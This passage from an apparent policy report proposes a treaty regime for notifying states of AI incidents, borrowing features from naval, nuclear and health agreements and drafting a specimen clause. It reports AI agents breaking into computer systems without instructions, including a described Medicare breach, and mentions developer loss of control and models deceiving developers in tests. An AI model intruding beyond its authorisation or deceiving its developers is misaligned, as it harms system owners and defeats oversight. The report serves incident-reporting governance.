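The channel is most likely to work when the country receiving a message badly wants the information. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who calls the hotline "a step in the right direction", gives the example of AI agents that get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would now assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. China seems to have taken General Milley's call in 2020 because it wanted similar reassurance.

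A government has less reason to report an accident that the other side has not noticed. The notice might reveal what the country's best model can do and where its developer's safeguards are weak. In a close technological race, this makes C, the harm a state does itself by disclosing, unusually high. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A notice could leave out how the model works and still give the details a victim needs first, which are the time of the intrusion, the systems it reached and what the agent left behind.

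None of this would help a third country. If American AI agents were loose on the internet, the United States could warn China through the new channel but would have no obligation to warn Australia. Elmgren and Koh respond that other countries could join later. The 1972 naval agreement offers some precedent for a bilateral arrangement spreading, since the Soviet Union signed a similar one with the United Kingdom, but not until 1986.

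## Which treaty features could carry over to AI incidents

Each of the three older agreements is strong on some parts of a notification rule and weak on others. Drafters of an AI agreement could therefore borrow parts from each instead of copying one whole.

| Part | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Early Notification Convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A collision or other incident between the two sides' ships or aircraft | An accident at a listed facility, with a release that may cross a border and could matter abroad | One case of a listed disease, or two "yes" answers to four questions |
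| Notifier | Each navy | The state with jurisdiction or control over the facility | The state where the event occurs |
| Recipient | The other navy, through attachés | States at risk and the IAEA | The WHO |
| Deadline | None | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment |
| Required content | "Appropriate" information | Nature, time and place, then eight kinds of detail | Details such as laboratory results, source, cases and deaths |
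| Checking by others | Both navies were usually present | No right to question a state that has reported nothing | Verification requests, with 24 hours for a first reply |
| Consequences | None, apart from complaints at the yearly review | Arbitration or a court case, unless the state has opted out | No sanctions |

None of the three treaties penalizes a state for failing to report an incident. The United States and China are unlikely to accept a penalty for AI when they have not accepted one for reactors or epidemics, so an AI agreement would have to rely on other provisions to encourage reporting.

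### Events to report before anyone is hurt

The simplest feature to adapt is the IHR's list of diseases that countries must always report, such as smallpox. An AI list could start with the three events that Gomez and colleagues propose: stolen model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control.

The comparison with smallpox is weakest for loss of control. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but no test establishes that a developer has lost control of a model. A treaty could instead list an observable act, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system when nobody told it to. This rule would have covered the Medicare breach as soon as OpenAI documented it. The rule would leave out a model that deceives its developer during a test, but at that stage other countries have little to protect themselves against.

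*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes another definition of an incident. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, including a near miss. This ties reporting to the developer's written claims, so a developer that made few claims would have few incidents to report. The proposal also focuses on publicly released systems, so it probably would not have covered the experimental model behind the Medicare breach.

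### Questions for everything else

No list can anticipate every kind of incident, so the IHR add four questions. Their guidance on the first question, about seriousness, recognises that an event can be a significant risk even if nobody or hardly anybody has fallen ill. The 2024 amendments also name clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause among the events that must go through the questions, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A ministry cannot skip the test because it does not yet understand the disease. An AI version might ask:

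1. Could the event seriously harm people or essential services, even if it has not done so yet?
2. Did the AI system do something its developer neither intended nor expected?
3. Could the same thing happen in another country?
4. Does stopping it, or repairing the damage, require action by someone in another country?

The IHR rule that any two "yes" answers require notification would not work for AI incidents. Most outbreaks are local, so the question about international spread separates the dangerous ones from the rest. AI companies sell the same model worldwide, so the answer to that question would nearly always be "yes". If a popular chatbot unexpectedly started giving wrong advice about tax returns, for example, the answers on unexpectedness and international spread would both be "yes", and the developer's government would have to alert other countries to a fault that the company could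 fix by itself.

A better rule would require a "yes" to either the first or the fourth question, plus one more. The tax fault would then not need to be reported to other countries, but the Medicare breach still would, because it was unexpected and the Australian government had to secure its own server.

Even this rule could produce a great many notices, since OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations by October 2026. Governments could limit the number by sending one notice for all incidents with a shared cause. Gomez and colleagues group incidents this way by distinguishing technical, capability and contextual causes, each with its own time window.

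### Two clocks and a short first notice

The 24-hour deadline in the IHR starts only when a government finishes its assessment. In the proposed amendments that WHO (2023) compiled, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed that states must assess an event within 48 hours of their focal point receiving the relevant information. Russia and Malaysia proposed nearly the same. The final text of Article 6 has no such limit. The 48-hour assessment appears only in an annex, as a capacity that each country must develop.

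Washington and Moscow both supported a firmer time limit, but the duty to notify still did not include one. Negotiators of an AI agreement should probably expect similar resistance. They would also need two time limits, because the company usually learns of the incident before its government does. The company's time limit could start when an employee records the relevant facts, and the government's when it receives the company's message. Both events leave a date that someone can check later.

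A short deadline makes mistakes more likely. OpenAI took at least four weeks to notify Australia and still wrongly said there was no evidence that its model had accessed credentials. A standard form could reduce the damage by offering three answers to each question: "found", "checked and not found", and "not yet checked". An agency that reads "not yet checked" beside "credentials" would know to change its passwords.

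Governments would correct their first notice in later updates. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires updates on the emergency, including its "foreseeable or actual termination". An AI agreement should also require notice of when an incident ends, because governments that have disconnected systems or put staff on night duty need to know when they can lift those measures.

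### Companies, contact points and the missing domestic law

A contact point for AI incidents needs both an engineer who can understand a notice and the authority to ask the company for more information. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting in London of 36 experts from 12 countries, warns that regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the legal power to act on it.

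Small countries may not be able to staff such an office around the clock, but they would mostly receive notices, which takes less expertise than investigating a developer. Many already have a national computer emergency response team that handles cyberattack warnings at any hour. Australia's problem was that staff checked an inbox only once a day, and a telephone number would have solved most of it.

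Getting information from companies is harder. The International Health Regulations (IHR) require local health workers to pass essential information upwards immediately and, as amended in 2024, also require states to adjust their laws where necessary. An AI agreement would need an equivalent commitment from states to make companies report. Otherwise, what governments could report to each other would depend on what companies chose to disclose.

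A reporting commitment that covers only developers would miss some incidents, because developers know how a model behaves but the businesses that use it see its effects on customers. The Future Society notes that confidentiality terms in their contracts typically prevent either from seeing the other's data. Domestic laws could make those terms unenforceable when either one reports to the contact point.

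The United States has no federal law of this kind. Until Congress passes one, the government could promise only to share information it already has, which would not have helped Australia in August 2026.

### Asking about an incident that nobody has reported

No organisation can question governments about AI incidents as the WHO can about disease, and the current US administration would probably oppose creating one. An AI agreement could instead let any party ask another to verify a reported incident, and require that party to acknowledge the request within 24 hours.

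A rival state could use requests to verify a suspected incident to fish for secrets, for example by asking whether any of a country's companies had lost control of a model that month. The International Health Regulations partly guard against this, because the World Health Organization must tell a government which reports it wants to verify. An AI agreement could likewise require the asking state to attach its evidence, such as the times of an intrusion and the network addresses it came from, and could limit the answer to that event.

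The government that receives the request would also need to be allowed to answer "we do not know yet", with a date for its next reply. Otherwise, it might honestly deny something that later proves true.

If a state acknowledges the request but sends nothing useful, the asking state should be free to warn others. The 2024 amendments to the IHR moved slightly in this direction. If a government declines the WHO's offer to help assess a serious risk, the WHO now "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other states.

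### What victims, security firms and cloud providers can see

A verification request depends on someone outside the company having noticed the incident and having some idea where it came from. Unlike fallout, the traces of an intrusion by an AI agent are mostly in records that different companies own and can delete.

A victim that keeps and reviews logs can see when the intruder arrived, which addresses it used, what commands it ran and which files it left behind. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack three days after it ended, but Services Australia had noticed nothing in 12 weeks. Even a careful victim may be unable to tell an AI agent from a person using automated tools, let alone identify the model.

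A 2023 case involving human hackers suggests how detection works in practice. In June, the US State Department found unusual entries in its e-mail logs and alerted Microsoft, which ran the service. The department could see the entries because it paid for more detailed logs than many other customers had. Microsoft traced the activity to hackers in China who were using a stolen digital key. In 2024 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

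In December 2020, the security firm FireEye was investigating a break-in on its own network when it discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. Several US government departments had been running the infected updates for months without noticing. The United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service four months after the discovery.

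Identifying the attacker in such cases usually requires combining records. The victim has the address of an attacking server, the cloud provider that owns the server knows which customer rented it, and a security firm may recognise methods from earlier attacks. These firms often operate in different countries, so a government may need foreign help before it knows whom to ask.

One advantage of AI agents over human spies is that a developer running an agent on its own computers may have a transcript of everything the agent did. OpenAI's search of its records was expensive because the company had to look for intrusions without knowing their targets or dates. A victim's evidence would narrow the search to one target on one night, which should make it far cheaper. Verification requests could therefore help even an honest company find an incident it had overlooked.

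The advantage disappears if the agent runs on stolen or openly released weights, because any transcript then belongs to whoever runs the model.

### Keeping a notice from becoming a guide to attack

A notice about an AI incident may describe a weakness that other attackers can use. Services Australia took five days to confirm the weakness that OpenAI had reported. If OpenAI had sent its message to 50 governments at once, all of them would have learned about the vulnerable Australian server before Australia had fixed it. The owner of a vulnerable system should therefore be told first, and until the owner has fixed the weakness, other governments should get a version of the notice that omits its location.

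Both the nuclear and the health rules protect sensitive information. The 1986 convention lets recipients use the fuller report without restriction unless the notifying state provided it in confidence. The IHR go further. According to the WHO, it generally may not share a state's report with other states without that state's consent until certain conditions are met. These include a declared emergency, confirmed international spread, and evidence that the affected state lacks the capacity to prevent further spread. An AI agreement could similarly allow wider distribution once the same kind of attack had reached a second country.

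Cybersecurity specialists already share this kind of information in confidence. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, which marks a message red if only the named recipients may see it, amber if others in their organisations may see it too, green if it may be shared with the professional community, and clear if anyone may see it. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the manufacturer privately and wait before publishing. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days for a repair.

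These practices depend on trust, which is harder to maintain between rivals. Microsoft gives selected security firms early details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare defences. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese participant for leaking confidential details, and in 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, it restricted what some Chinese participants receive. Microsoft kept the arrangement but shared less detail, which seems the most realistic model for a US–China channel. A notice can describe the suspicious traffic a government should look for without including a working method of attack.

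Legal protection alone does not produce much sharing. A 2015 US law shielded companies from some lawsuits when they shared signs of cyberattacks with the government. But participation in the main automated sharing system fell sharply between 2020 and 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

Confidentiality also helps less when the secret is what a model can do. If an American AI agent breaks into a well-defended Chinese network, even a notice without technical details reveals to Beijing that an American model can do this.

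### Military systems and models without a home state

The 1972 agreement covered armed forces, while the 1986 convention made reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. States are more likely to sign an AI agreement that follows the 1986 convention and makes military reporting voluntary, because no major power will agree to report faults in its weapons to a rival. But this exemption could exclude much of what the agreement is meant to cover. Companies sell the same models to armed forces and civilians, so a government could call almost any frontier model military.

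Drafters could narrow the military exemption by basing it on who is operating the system at the time. If a company's own staff were testing a model, the duty to report would apply, even if an army also used that model. Incidents involving an agent run by soldiers would be exempt, though states could report them voluntarily, as under Article 3 of the nuclear convention. This might exempt the most dangerous incidents, which the older agreements on military crises would then have to cover.

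It can also be unclear which state should notify, because a model, unlike a reactor, can run in many places at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's openly released model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the firm's liability is relatively clear, but it is legally unsettled whether the American company shares it.

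Tran discusses compensation, but notification has the same gap. The American developer cannot see what happens on the firm's computers. If the firm deploys the chatbot on rented servers in a third country, at least three governments could each expect another to send the warning.

The most practical way to decide who must report an AI incident is to adapt the IHR rule on reporting evidence of a health risk abroad. An AI agreement could place the duty on whichever government first has good evidence of the incident, wherever the model came from. Several governments might then report the same event, which is a much smaller problem than nobody reporting it.

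### Regular meetings and protection for those who report

The Secretary of the US Navy and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the 1972 agreement, which the US Navy calls "operational in nature". The officers at its yearly reviews could change how their ships and pilots behaved. Officials at an AI review could not change how a company tests its agents, so developers would have to attend when their own incidents were on the agenda. They will not want to discuss failures in front of competitors or a foreign government, but each could attend only for its own cases.

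Yearly meetings would probably be too infrequent, since Australia's breach, OpenAI's notice and the government's review all happened within five months. Two meetings a year, each covering every notice, request and unanswered message since the last, would give officials a better chance to correct a habit before it causes another incident. Either government could still cancel the meetings in a political dispute, as China did with the maritime talks in 2022.

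Countries also need some assurance that reporting an incident won't leave them worse off than staying silent. Other countries suspended flights from South Africa after it reported Omicron. A country that reports an AI incident might likewise see other governments ban its developer's products. The parties could promise not to impose a ban on the basis of a notice alone, but this would be about as hard to enforce as Article 43 of the IHR, since a frightened government would find other reasons for a ban.

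If the law protects companies that report incidents, a careless developer might report one to escape punishment for it. Domestic law could prevent this by barring regulators from using a company's report as evidence against it, while still letting them punish negligence that they prove from other records.

Employees may be the only unofficial source for an incident that leaves no public trace. The IHR protect such sources weakly, because the WHO must share the unofficial reports it receives with states and may keep the source confidential only "where it is duly justified". An AI agreement should instead keep names secret unless the source agrees to disclosure. The Future Society goes further, recommending that domestic laws void non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to stop staff from reporting AI hazards to the authorities. Anonymous reports can be false or malicious, so they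 should lead to a verification request before any wider warning.

### A specimen clause

The listed events and the two clocks could fit into a short text:

1. Each party shall notify the other parties when it, or a frontier developer under its jurisdiction or control, has reasonable grounds to believe that one of the following has happened, whether or not it has harmed anyone:
   - someone has copied the weights of a listed model without the developer's permission;
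   - a model has given a user substantial help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
   - an AI agent has broken into someone else's computer system without instructions to do so.
2. Each party shall require developers to inform its contact point within 24 hours after any employee first records those grounds. The contact point shall send a first notice within 12 hours of receiving that report, or credible evidence from another source.
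3. The notifying party shall send an update within 72 hours of the first notice, and further updates at least every 14 days until the danger has ended.
4. These duties do not apply to AI systems that armed forces are operating.

"Listed" models would be those on a list that the parties agreed on and regularly renewed. In a hypothetical case, a developer in country A stores the weights of a listed model on a protected server, and on Monday morning an engineer notices unusual traffic from the weekend.

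| Hour | Time | Event | Position under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, 9 a.m. | An engineer sees that 900 gigabytes have left a server and logs a possible backup fault | No duty yet |
| 3 | Monday, noon | A colleague records that the server holds the weights and that the transfer used the login of a contractor on leave | The developer's 24 hours begin |
| 8 | Monday, 5 p.m. | The developer cancels the login and asks the cloud provider in country B that received the files to preserve its records | The clock is running |
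| 20 | Tuesday, 5 a.m. | The developer confirms that the files contain the complete weights | The clock is running |
| 26 | Tuesday, 11 a.m. | The developer informs country A's contact point | One hour early; the government's 12 hours begin |
| 36 | Tuesday, 9 p.m. | Country A sends the first notice to the other parties | Two hours early |
| 44 | Wednesday, 5 a.m. | Country B obtains the provider's records, which show that the customer paid with a stolen card and emptied the server on Sunday | Voluntary help |
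| 108 | Friday, 9 p.m. | Country A sends its update | On the deadline |

The first notice is short. It reports that someone copied the complete weights of a listed model over the weekend. The developer has seen no sign of their use and has not yet checked whether the thief took anything else. The notice includes a digital fingerprint of the files so that hosting companies can search for copies. Changing a single number in a file changes its fingerprint, so this works only if the thief hasn't bothered to alter the files.

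The update adds how the thief got in and, in general terms, what the model does well. If the model is good at finding software flaws, other governments can speed up repairs to their own systems.

The EU's Code of Practice would have given the developer until hour 123 to report to the AI Office. Under the clause, other governments learn of the incident at hour 36, and country B gets the provider's records eight hours later.

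### Where the clause fails

The case goes well because an engineer checked the traffic records on Monday. If nobody had checked them until September, the warning would have come months after the theft, even if every later step had met its deadline.

The words "reasonable grounds" also leave room for delay. A cautious manager could argue that the stolen login proved nothing by itself, and that the developer had reasonable grounds only once it identified the files at hour 20. This would move the developer's deadline from hour 27 to hour 44. Treating every suspicious transfer as reasonable grounds would remove this argument but cause many false alarms.

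Other countries can do little about stolen weights even if they are notified promptly, because nobody can recall a copied file. By contrast, the owner of a server that an agent has broken into can change its passwords within the hour. In the earlier model, a report of theft has a low benefit, B, and a high cost, C, since it embarrasses the developer and reveals that the model is in unknown hands. Governments may therefore have the least reason to report weight theft, even though it is the easiest of the three events to define.

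If the thief publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without its developer's knowledge. The third event on the list would still cover an agent that then autonomously broke into a hospital, but only if some party had jurisdiction over the developer or found its own evidence. If the developer had already released the weights openly, there would have been no theft to report.

The hardest problem arises when the thief works for one of the parties. If country A suspects country B's intelligence service, the clause still obliges A to tell B within hours that it has discovered the theft, which gives B time to hide the evidence. Letting A withhold a notice from a state it suspects would solve this, but A could then claim suspicion whenever it didn't want to report. A treaty with many parties could at least require A to warn every party except B. In an agreement between only the United States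 and China, each would often be the other's first suspect, so the exception could remove the duty to report stolen weights altogether.
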